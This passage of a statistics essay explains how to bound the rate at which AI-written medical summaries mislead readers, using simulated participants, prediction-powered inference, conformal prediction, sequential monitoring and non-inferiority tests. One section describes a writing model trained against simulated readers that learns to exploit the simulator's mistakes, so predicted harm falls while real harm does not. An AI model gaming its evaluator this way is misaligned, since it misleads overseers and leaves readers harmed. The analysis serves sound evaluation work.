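R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For 200 people the bound is 1.5%, or one reader in 67. To bring it below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 people and no harm among them, which at $5 a person would cost $150,000. If some participants are harmed, the team needs more:

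| People harmed in the sample | 95% upper bound on the rate | People needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

Even a text that meets the standard may fail the test. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, a study of 30,000 people has only a 22% chance of finding no harm. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

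The usual normal interval can't be used here. Its width depends on the estimated variance, p(1 − p)/n, which is zero when the observed harm rate p is zero, so the team would report a harm rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. The interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for a mean has the same problem when no participant is harmed and the model predicts no harm, because the variances of the errors and of the predictions are both zero. Tuning can cause the same problem even if the model predicts some harm. If all the human answers are the same, their covariance with the predictions is zero, so the estimated lambda is zero and the estimate uses only the human answers.

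If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, about 82% of studies with 200 people will find no harm. Those studies would all report an interval that contains only zero, so the nominal 95% interval would cover the true rate only about 18% of the time. The bound above is the zero-event case of the exact binomial interval, which assumes only that participants are independent random draws from the population.

### Harms that the model misses

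Predictions might seem to offer a way around the need for 30,000 people, since the model can check any number of cases and flag those in which it expects harm. Suppose the model flags 2% of readers, and the team has tested 1,000 people drawn at random. Of these, 20 were flagged and 980 were not. The overall harm rate is the sum of two parts:

(share flagged × harm rate among the flagged) + (share unflagged × harm rate among the unflagged)

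With enough predictions, the team can find almost exactly what shares of people the model flags and doesn't flag. It can also estimate the harm rate among flagged people with relatively little extra testing. But only testing unflagged people provides evidence about harms the model misses. If none of the 980 unflagged people tested was harmed, the upper bound on that group's harm rate is 3/980, or 0.31%, however many predictions the team adds. To bound missed harms below 1 in 10,000, the team still needs to test nearly 30,000 unflagged people.

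Good data on flagged readers doesn't change this. Suppose the team tests many of them and finds that 10% are harmed, which amounts to 0.2% of all readers. If the model flags four in five harmed readers, the ones it misses make up another 0.05% of all readers. If it flags only two in five, they make up another 0.3%. Finding no harm among 980 unflagged people would rule out only catch rates below about two in five. The team could use the catch rate for a more common kind of harm, which has enough cases to measure, but it would then be assuming that the model misses rare harms no more often than common ones.

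*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) uses a related inequality to build an exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes. The harm rate can't exceed the share of cases the model flags plus the share in which a person is harmed without a flag. The method bounds the flagged share with the large prediction-only sample and the missed share with human answers alone, dividing the permitted chance of error between the two. The bound counts every flagged reader as harmed, so it is useful when the model raises few false alarms. In the example, it would be about 2.3%, much worse than the 0.63% the team would get from 1,000 human answers with two people harmed.

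### Choosing whom to ask

Flags are more useful for deciding which people to test. If the team knows each group's share of the population, it can test more people from the flagged group and weight the results by those shares. The overall estimate is most precise when the number tested in each group is proportional to the group's share times the standard deviation of its prediction errors.

Suppose harm affects 10% of the flagged 2% and 1 in 2,000 of everyone else, which makes the overall rate 0.25%. Within each group the model's prediction is the same for everyone, so the standard deviation of the errors is that of the answers, 0.3 for the flagged group and 0.022 for the rest. With 1,000 people and group shares known exactly:

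| Design | Flagged people tested | Unflagged people tested | Standard error of the overall rate | Upper bound for the unflagged if none is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 20 | 980 | 0.15 points | 0.31% |
| Best for the overall rate | 215 | 785 | 0.09 points | 0.38% |

Testing more flagged people reduces the standard error as much as nearly tripling the sample would. But it leaves fewer unflagged people to reveal harms that the model misses, so the bound for that group gets looser. There is also a two-in-three chance that none of the 785 unflagged people is harmed. In that case, the normal formula would put the group's rate at exactly zero and give an overall interval of about 0.12% to 0.28%, even though missed harms could add as much as 0.37 percentage points. A team should test more flagged people if it wants a precise estimate, and more unflagged people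 if it wants to rule out unexpected harms.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) developed the general version of this approach in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. The researcher divides the cases in advance into groups, called strata, draws a fixed number from each, and calculates a tuned estimate for each group with its own lambda. The overall estimate is the weighted average of the group estimates. If lambda is fixed and the same for every group, and the number drawn from each group is proportional to its share of the population, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of the ordinary version. The two variances are equal only if the average answer and the average prediction are the same in every group. Since the best allocation depends on answers not yet collected, Fisch and colleagues use the model's stated confidence to guess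 how much the errors will vary in each group. A bad guess affects the estimate's precision but not its large-sample validity.

They tested the method on ratings of whether a machine-written summary was fully supported by its source, dividing 2,727 summaries into ten groups by the model's scores. With 300 human ratings, the interval was about as narrow as one from 600 human ratings alone. As with the earlier labelling studies, the gains may be smaller with simulated participants. Their interval is also for the overall mean, and its guarantee holds only in large samples.

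The team can still report a separate interval for each group, as long as it chose the groups beforehand. If 100 of the 200 participants are over 60, and the share misled and the correlation are the same as in the running example, the interval for that group is plus or minus 7.9 points, compared with 5.6 for everyone. With ten groups of 20 people, each interval is plus or minus 18 points, ignoring the error from estimating a separate lambda for each group. If the ten intervals are independent, the chance that at least one misses its group's true share is 40%. Raising each interval's coverage to 99.5% reduces that chance to about 5%, but widens each interval to plus or minus 25 points.

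### Quantiles and the tail

When answers are on a scale, the team can estimate a high quantile instead of the average. Suppose each reader guesses how many patients in 100 the treatment helps, and the team measures how far each guess is from the truth. The 95th percentile is the error that only one reader in 20 exceeds. The team can estimate it with the method described earlier for medians, and it is more useful than the average to a team worried about bad outcomes.

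The further into the tail the quantile lies, the fewer people in the sample provide information about it. By the 3/n rule, the largest of n errors has a 95% chance of exceeding the 99.9th percentile only if n is at least about 3,000. With 200 people, the only upper limit on that percentile is the end of the scale. Predictions can't replace the missing answers, because the correction at each candidate value still depends on how often people's errors exceed it.

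A quantile of readers' errors also differs from a quantile across summaries. Estimating how bad the worst tenth of summaries are requires several readers per summary. With only one reader each, every summary appears to mislead either everybody or nobody. Even with 50 readers per summary, chance makes the summaries look slightly more varied than they are. In the earlier example, the observed shares would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points instead of the true 15.

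### Setting a limit on average risk

Sometimes the team can change what readers see. Suppose the service scores each summary for its risk of misleading people and withholds those above a threshold. The team wants the loosest threshold that still keeps the share of readers misled by a published summary below 25%. *Risk control* is a way to choose such a threshold with a guarantee. It works as follows:

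1. Fix a list of thresholds, from the strictest to the loosest.
2. For each threshold, count the participants who would have seen a summary and been misled by it, and calculate a 95% upper bound on the rate.
3. Move down the list while the upper bound stays below 25%, and keep the last threshold that passes.

| Summaries withheld | Participants misled by a published summary, out of 200 | 95% upper bound |
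|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 12% |
| 30% | 30 | 20% |
| 20% | 38 | 24% |
| 10% | 48 | 30% |
| none | 60 | 36% |

The team would withhold 20% of the summaries. In at least 95% of repeated studies, the chosen threshold would keep the true rate at or below 25%. Because the team would stop at the first failure, it could check several thresholds without widening each bound.

Einbinder and colleagues add predictions to step 2, which can tighten the bounds and make the chosen threshold less strict. They keep lambda at 1 to get a guarantee that holds at any sample size, since tuning it would require additional data. They tested several versions on image recognition, where the system had to list plausible labels for each picture and include the right one at least 85% of the time. Each version was allowed a 10% chance of choosing a setting that failed this standard. With 130 labelled pictures, the version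 based on the normal approximation chose such a setting 18% of the time. The version with exact bounds for yes-or-no outcomes worked best with small samples, and a version using the betting method described earlier was better with a few thousand labels.

The guarantee still concerns an average. The 25% in the example counts people as not misled if their summary was withheld, so up to 31% of those who do see a summary could be misled. Ruling out rare harms still takes as many people as before. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 200 participants, the upper bound from human answers is never below 1.5%, so even the strictest threshold could not be shown to meet the limit.

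### A range for one person's answer

*Conformal prediction* gives a range for the next person's answer instead of an average. In its simplest form, called split conformal prediction, the researcher takes a model that has not learned from the 200 participants and proceeds as follows:

1. Predict each participant's answer and record the size of the error.
2. Sort the 200 errors and take the 191st smallest.
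3. For a new person, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 191st smallest error is 35 and the model predicts that a reader will guess 40 patients in 100, the range is 5 to 75. The proof requires the new person to come from the same population as the 200 people. The new person's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201, so it has a 191/201, or 95%, chance of being one of the smallest 191, however bad the model is.

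This is *marginal coverage*, which averages over the whole population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. In general, 95% marginal coverage allows 0% coverage in a group that makes up 5% of the population, or 50% coverage in a group that makes up 10%.

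For yes-or-no questions the result can be even less helpful. In the earlier population, half of readers have a 9% chance of being misled and the rest have a 35% or 75% chance. A model that knows these chances exactly can reach 95% coverage by predicting that the low-risk half will answer correctly and that anyone else could answer either way. Its predictions are wrong for only 4.5% of readers, but that group includes every low-risk reader who is misled.

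*Conditional coverage* would remove this problem by requiring a 95% chance of being right for people of every description. This is impossible in any useful sense without assumptions about the population, if descriptions are so detailed that no two people share one. Barber and colleagues attribute the result to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. For any new reader, there is a group of people so similar to that reader that the sample almost certainly contains none of them. A second population could be identical to the first except that everyone in this group guesses 90 patients in 100. A sample of 200 looks the same in both populations, so the method must give this reader the same range in both. For 95% coverage in the second population, that range must contain 90 at least 95% of the time. The same argument applies to 10, 50 or any other guess, so the range must contain each possible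 answer at least 95% of the time.

A team might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues prove that this is almost as hard. They start with the 10% of cases whose answers are most surprising given the descriptions. The guarantee covers only groups defined by description, and this group is defined by its answers. But suppose someone draws a very long list of cases from the population and treats the list as a population of its own. No two people on it have the same description, so each description identifies one case, and the surprising cases form a group defined by description. The method must cover 95% of them. A sample of 200 from a long enough list is practically indistinguishable from a sample of the original population, so the method must cover 95% of the surprising cases there too.

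The method can thus miss only about 5% of the hardest 10% of cases, or 0.5% of all cases. Apart from variants that sometimes report an empty range, the team can do essentially no better than to report a 99.5% range for everybody. If errors follow a normal distribution, that range is 43% wider than the 95% range. With 200 people, the 99.5% range is based on the largest error in the sample. For groups that make up 1% of the population, the team would need at least 1,999 people to calculate any range.

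The same difficulty applies to estimating a reader's own chance of being misled, which is the average answer among everyone with the same description. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for such averages and for medians. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes that, without assumptions, finding the median answer for people with the same description is fundamentally as hard as predicting the next person's answer. Researchers can get narrower ranges by assuming that similar people answer similarly, but when descriptions are detailed, a small sample contains too few similar people to test that assumption.

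The team can still get coverage for a limited number of groups if it names them in advance. It can apply the conformal procedure within each group, such as readers over 60 and younger readers. Each group needs at least 19 people for a 95% range, so 200 participants can support about ten groups that don't overlap. Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups by giving each person the widest range from any group they belong to. But the guarantee becomes useless again if the list of groups is too rich. For a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, this happens with 200 people if the team describes each reader by 401 numbers and asks for coverage in every group defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of those numbers.

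## Judging a safety claim about text

Suppose the service wants to tell the public that "at most 0.1% of readers are seriously misled" by its summaries. Nobody can test this claim as written, because it leaves six things unspecified.

| Part of the claim | What is still open | A version the team could test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Which summaries, and whether each counts equally | Every summary the service publishes in October, weighted by how often people open it |
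| Readers | Whose reactions count | Adult users in one country |
| Harm measure | What "seriously misled" means | The reader says, straight after reading, that they would stop a prescribed medicine |
| Time span | Per reading, per week or per year | One reading |
| Threshold | 0.1% of what | 1 reading in 1,000 |
| Confidence | Not given | A 95% upper bound |

Weighting matters because people read some summaries far more than others. Suppose 1% of the summaries get half of all readings and seriously mislead 0.15% of their readers, while the rest seriously mislead 0.02%. The average summary then seriously misleads about 0.02% of its readers, but about 0.085% of all readings leave the reader seriously misled.

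The time span can change the figure even more. Someone who opens five summaries a week reads 260 a year. If each reading carried an independent 0.1% risk, the service would seriously mislead 23% of such readers at least once a year. If instead the same 0.1% of people were misled every time, the yearly figure would stay at 0.1%. A study in which each person reads one summary can't distinguish these cases.

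A safety claim can be true and still allow harm to many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If a service of that size showed each user one such text a week, a bound of 0.1% would still allow it to seriously mislead up to 1.2 million people a week.

By the 3/n rule, the claim needs at least 3,000 people and no harm among them. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases that number to about 6,900. The survey question must also be very reliable. If 1% of participants click at random on a yes-or-no question, about 0.5% of all participants will report a harm that never happened, which is five times the threshold. The team would need to ask a follow-up question, or check what the people who reported harm did, before it could test the claim.

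### When the service or the simulator changes

An interval that is valid when the team computes it can be wrong a month later. In the running case, the average prediction was 42% and the rectifier was −10 points. Suppose the service then switches to a new model for writing summaries, and the new summaries mislead 45% of readers, but the average prediction rises only to 44%. If the team reuses the old rectifier, it will report 34%. It needs new human answers to find out that the simulated readers now underestimate the share by one point instead of overestimating it by ten.

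The repair takes less work if the service stays the same and only the simulator changes, for instance because a company retired the model. The team can run the new model on the original 200 cases and on the prediction-only sample, then compute a new rectifier using the human answers it already has. To detect unannounced changes, it can send the simulator the same few hundred prompts every week and compare the results.

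Services change too often to run a full study after every change, so the team may prefer to ask a few readers every day and raise an alarm when the harm rate crosses a limit. Ordinary confidence intervals don't work for these daily checks because they need a sample size fixed in advance. For systems that make risk decisions, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends intervals that stay valid under constant checking, though its own tests use simple thresholds.

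The gambler from the betting interval can do this job by betting only that the share misled is above the limit, say 35%. After each reader, the gambler multiplies the money by

1 + stake × (answer − 0.35)

where the answer is 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is still at most 5% while the true share is at or below 35%, so the team can check every day and sound the alarm at 20.

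Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, add predictions to this game. The model predicts an answer for every reader, and the team asks a random one in ten. For readers who aren't asked, the predicted answer sets the multiplier. For those who answer, the team subtracts the predicted multiplier from the real one, multiplies the difference by ten, and adds the result to the predicted multiplier. On average, this equals the multiplier that human answers alone would have given, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. The stake has to be small enough that the money can't become negative. The model can keep learning from new answers during monitoring, as long as it uses only past data.

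Suppose the true share rises to 45%. With the best stakes, human answers alone would trigger the alarm after roughly 140 people. Adding predictions from a model that is wrong for 24% of readers, as in the running case, would raise that to about 150, while a model wrong for 10% would lower it to about 80. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also warns that a poor automatic judge can increase the amount of human data needed. Small limits take longer to monitor. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate triples to 0.3%, the human-only alarm takes around 2,300 answers.

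Csillag and colleagues tested their monitor on a model that predicts forest types, and simulated a decline in its accuracy by corrupting more and more labels. They collected true labels for about 0.5% of cases. The prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm much sooner than one that used the labels alone. A monitor that used the predictions without correction was faster still, but it raised the alarm before the error rate had crossed the limit. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a similar gain on the same kind of data. Readers' reactions are harder to predict than forest types, so predictions would probably help less in a monitor for the summaries.

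### Texts chosen because they scored well

Suppose the service writes 20 versions of each summary and publishes the one that misleads the fewest simulated readers. The true share of readers misled averages 30% across versions, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The predicted shares have the same average and standard deviation, and their correlation with the true shares is 0.5. The published version will have a predicted share of about 2% but a true share of about 16%.

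Selection has helped, since 16% is much better than 30%. But the team can't learn the 16% from its earlier study, because the average error on randomly chosen versions is zero. The rectifier is therefore zero, and the corrected estimate stays at 2%. The warning sign is a gap between the predictions and people's answers that appears only among published texts. To fix the estimate, the team must define its population as the texts that survive selection and draw its human sample from them.

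The problem gets worse if the service trains its writing model to score well with simulated readers. Training then favours any text that gets high scores from them, including text that works only on them, so a correlation measured on ordinary summaries no longer applies. If the predicted harm keeps falling while new human answers stay the same, the service is probably exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

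Human tests can also produce a false winner, just as a search over 20 prompts can. If the team tests 20 versions on 200 people each and every version actually misleads 30% of people, the best will appear to mislead about 24%. This problem isn't visible from the winner's result alone, so the first question is how many versions the team tested. The simplest fix is to retest the winner on new people. Otherwise, the team can widen all 20 intervals, as it would for separate groups of readers.

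### What people do after the survey

The claim about medicine depends on what readers say they would do. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) studied a related problem, the difference between believing a false claim and being willing to share it. They used three surveys, on health (486 participants), climate change (377) and pandemic politics (708), in which participants had rated false claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals". They gave models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 a profile of each participant, describing that person's attitudes and the people they talked to, and asked for that person's answers.

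| Survey | Belief and sharing, people | Belief and sharing, simulated | Simulated and real belief | Simulated and real sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (US, 2023) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Climate change (US, 2025) | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Pandemic politics (South Korea, 2020) | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

All the figures are rank correlations. In the first two columns of figures, the simulated participants treated belief and sharing as almost the same thing, while people often separated them. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. A team that measured people's belief in a claim and used simulated participants to infer how far it would spread would therefore be badly wrong. A separate rectifier for each outcome would remove this bias.

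The last two columns estimate rho by comparing the averaged predictions of all the models with the answers of the same people. Even with unlimited predictions, these estimates imply a gain in effective sample size of at most 11% for belief and 8% for sharing, and almost none for sharing in the Korean survey. The simulated answers also depended far too much on the profiles, which explained 58% to 87% of the variation in them but only 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers. The make-up of a person's social circle helped to predict both outcomes in people but had little effect on the simulated answers.

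Sharing in these surveys is only a stated intention. To find out what people do, the team has to follow some of them up, using the survey answers as predictions of behaviour. Suppose 2,300 people answer the medicine question and 5% say they would stop. With their consent, the team checks pharmacy records for a random 300, of whom 15 had said they would stop. Six of the 300 did stop, including four of the 15. The correlation between saying and doing is about 0.40, and the tuned estimate of the share who stop is 2%, with a standard error of 0.75 points instead of the 0.81 from the 300 records alone. The survey answers alone would have given a figure two and a half times as high. In another study they could give one that is too low, for instance if people don't admit what they intend to do.

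### Effects that build up

The effect of reading one summary may be too small to measure but become large with repetition. Suppose one summary raises the share of readers who hold some false belief from 30% to 30.2%. An experiment would need over 800,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the effect adds up over 50 readings, the share reaches 40%, and about 350 people per group would be enough, but the team would have to keep them in the study for weeks. A one-reading study that finds no effect is therefore poor evidence about long-term use.

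The solution is to randomise whole periods of use, so that one group reads the service's summaries for two months and the other reads something else. The predictions must also cover the whole period, and there is little evidence that simulated participants can provide such predictions. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people and GPT-4o edit a series of machine-written summaries for a given audience while the system tried to learn their preferences. With simulated participants, both learning methods beat the baseline after one article and then stopped improving. With people, only one method improved over ten articles, and everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting out sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue. Their final sample had only 30 people and the model is old, but a study of repeated use has to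 capture fatigue and habit.

If a reader repeats a false belief from the summary to people who never read it, the harm reaches them too, and an interval based on readers alone doesn't include that harm.

### Where these methods are already in use

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have adopted prediction-powered inference quickly because they already have automatic judges and too few human ratings. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau and colleagues (2024) suggest that the method could make it easier to certify an algorithm's fairness by estimating how its errors relate to people's sensitive characteristics. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) use a language model's confidence to decide which texts people should annotate.

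Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, audit chatbots' answers about the 2024 US presidential election. They test whether a chatbot answers the same factual question differently when the prompt describes a different kind of user. People rate how much two answers differ in substance, and GPT-5 mini predicts the ratings. Each pairing of a chatbot with two kinds of user has its own estimand, so there are many estimands with few human ratings each. For each pairing, they use all the other pairings to learn how GPT-5 mini's scores relate to human ratings, convert the scores accordingly, and then correct the result with that pairing's own human ratings. The confidence interval stays valid even if the pairings have nothing in common.

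They prove that this conversion can beat ordinary tuning in large samples only if the relationship isn't a straight line, since lambda already handles any straight-line rescaling. For example, suppose a judge gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 equally often, people's average ratings for those scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the ratings have a variance of 0.04 around each average. Converting the scores raises their squared correlation with the ratings from 0.50 to 0.67, which cuts the remaining variance by a third.

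A service that releases a new version every month could use the same method, learning from earlier versions but always correcting with answers about the current one. The audit measures how much the answers differ, but it would take a further study to show whether those differences changed anyone's vote.

Harmful content is a harder case because it is rare. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) estimated how many of about 1.46 million Swedish police reports from 2022 described hate crimes. Their classifier gave each report a probability. They drew 200 reports with chances proportional to these probabilities, and one of the researchers read them. They then weighted each hate crime found by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimate was 6,051 hate crimes, with a standard error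 of 548. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports for the same precision.

The gain is so large because the classifier was very good. It had learned from more than 49,000 confirmed hate crimes, and there is no comparable archive of cases in which a summary seriously misled a reader. A single report can also change the estimate drastically. If the probabilities of all the reports add up to 6,000 and the sample includes a hate crime that the classifier gave a probability of 1%, that one report adds 3,000 to the estimate.

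Waldetoft and colleagues also tried reading 100 reports that the classifier had labelled as hate crimes and 100 that it had not. They found no hate crimes in the second group, so the usual formula estimated that the classifier had missed none, with a standard error of zero. The overall estimate was 4,618, with a standard error of only 263. The estimate of zero missed hate crimes was certainly wrong, because experts had already confirmed 137 that the classifier had missed.

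Online platforms need the same kind of figure every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples posts with known probabilities, has a language model label them, and reports daily prevalence with confidence intervals. It checks the labels against a reference set, and separately examines how much labelling errors would change the results. Such a system can support a claim about how much forbidden content a platform's users see, but it does not measure whether that content harms them. The summaries in the running case would pass most content rules, because every sentence in them is accurate.

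### What a guaranteed-safe system would need

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than sampling can give. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose three components for AI systems whose failure would be serious. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate can be a proof that a violation is impossible or a proven upper limit on its probability.

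For the medical summaries, the specification would be the six-part claim written as a formula. The world model would have to predict what any reader would believe and do after reading any text the service could write. An interval about readers supplies a measured fact that the world model needs and that nobody can derive from first principles.

The confidence interval describes an average over the texts in the study, but the verifier has to cover every text the service could produce. The interval also has a 5% chance of error and applies to one population at one time, so any proof that relies on it has the same limits.

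A partial version is more realistic. A program could check that every summary states how many patients in 100 the treatment helps, and that the number matches the original study. The team could then use a sample of readers to estimate how often summaries that pass this check still mislead people. The check would hold for every summary, but the estimate would hold only on average. A rule that a program can check may also miss what matters. For example, a rule requiring accurate sentences would pass the summaries that originally worried the team.

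Later work tries to limit the risk of each output separately. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues consider a system that keeps many hypotheses about the world, weights them by how well they fit the data, and blocks an action if a cautious but plausible hypothesis gives it too high a chance of harm. Applied to a summary, this would limit the risk of that particular text, which an average cannot do. But the proofs assume that the system's hypotheses include the correct one, and nobody has a set of hypotheses about human readers that is likely to meet that condition.

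### Average risk or the worst case

Those who would accept a measured average can point to medicine and transport. An international guideline regards about 1,500 people as usually enough to study before approving a drug for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. By the 3/n rule, a study of that size can rule out a side effect only if it affects more than about one person in 500, so the service's 0.1% claim is stricter than what such a trial can show. Regulators accept the remaining risk because the drug has benefits and because they keep monitoring it after approval. Nobody asks for proof that a car can never kill, either. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving vehicles would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. That is the 3/n rule applied to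 miles.

The opposing argument is that later doses of a drug are the same as those tested in the trial, but a language model writes new text for each reader, and its developer may have trained it to keep people reading or to persuade them. Such training can produce text that severely harms a few people while the average harm stays low. On this view, the team should limit the harm from the worst text instead of the average text.

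To show that a set of summaries harms at most 1% of readers on average, the team needs to sample about 300 people and find no harm among them. To show that none of 1,000 summaries harms more than 1% of its readers, it needs about 990 people for each summary, or 990,000 in all, again with no harm. At $5 a person, that costs about $5 million, and the result doesn't cover the next summary the service writes.

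A strict worst-case standard would also rule out leaflets and newspapers written by people, since nobody has tested those to that standard. The case for it is strong only when something is searching for harmful text, whether a training process that rewards persuasion or a user trying to extract it. Then the team needs new data from human participants on the texts the search produces, and some limit on individual texts, such as rules that a program can check or a person who reads the riskiest ones. For a fixed version of a service that writes summaries without learning from its readers, the average is a reasonable standard, as it is for a drug.

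### Which claims the method can support

| Claim | Can a mixed-subjects study support it? |
|---|---|
| The revised summaries mislead fewer readers on average than the originals | Yes, if chance decides who reads which version |
| Between 25% and 36% of readers misunderstand October's summaries | Yes, for randomly sampled readers and summaries |
| The new version is at most 5 points worse than the old one | Yes, if the team fixes the 5 points beforehand |
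| At most 0.1% of readings make someone say they would stop their medicine | Only with at least 3,000 human answers, and predictions barely lower that number |
| Using the service for a year does no harm | Not from single readings |
| Next year's version will be as safe | No, because it needs new human answers |
| The service can't write a dangerous summary | No, because the study covers only the kind of texts it sampled |
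| No reader is worse off with the revision | No, because equal averages can hide individual harm |

The third claim is a *non-inferiority* test, and it may be the most useful one for a service that updates often. Drug regulators use the same approach. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration asked the makers of new diabetes drugs to estimate heart risk relative to a comparison treatment, and to show that the upper end of the 95% interval was below 1.8 before approval and eventually below 1.3.

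For the summaries, the team randomly assigns readers to the old or the new version. The new version passes if the upper end of the interval for the difference in the percentage of readers misled is below 5 points. If both versions actually mislead 30% of readers, the team needs about 1,320 people per version for an 80% chance of passing. With plentiful predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with the human results, it needs about 990. That saves about 660 people per update, or $3,300 at $5 each, minus the cost of the predictions.

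A series of such tests can still allow a slow decline. If each version is 4 percentage points worse than the last, every update has a chance of passing, but after five updates the share misled has risen from 30% to 50%. The team should therefore compare every new version with the same fixed reference, such as the original summaries or a leaflet written by a doctor.
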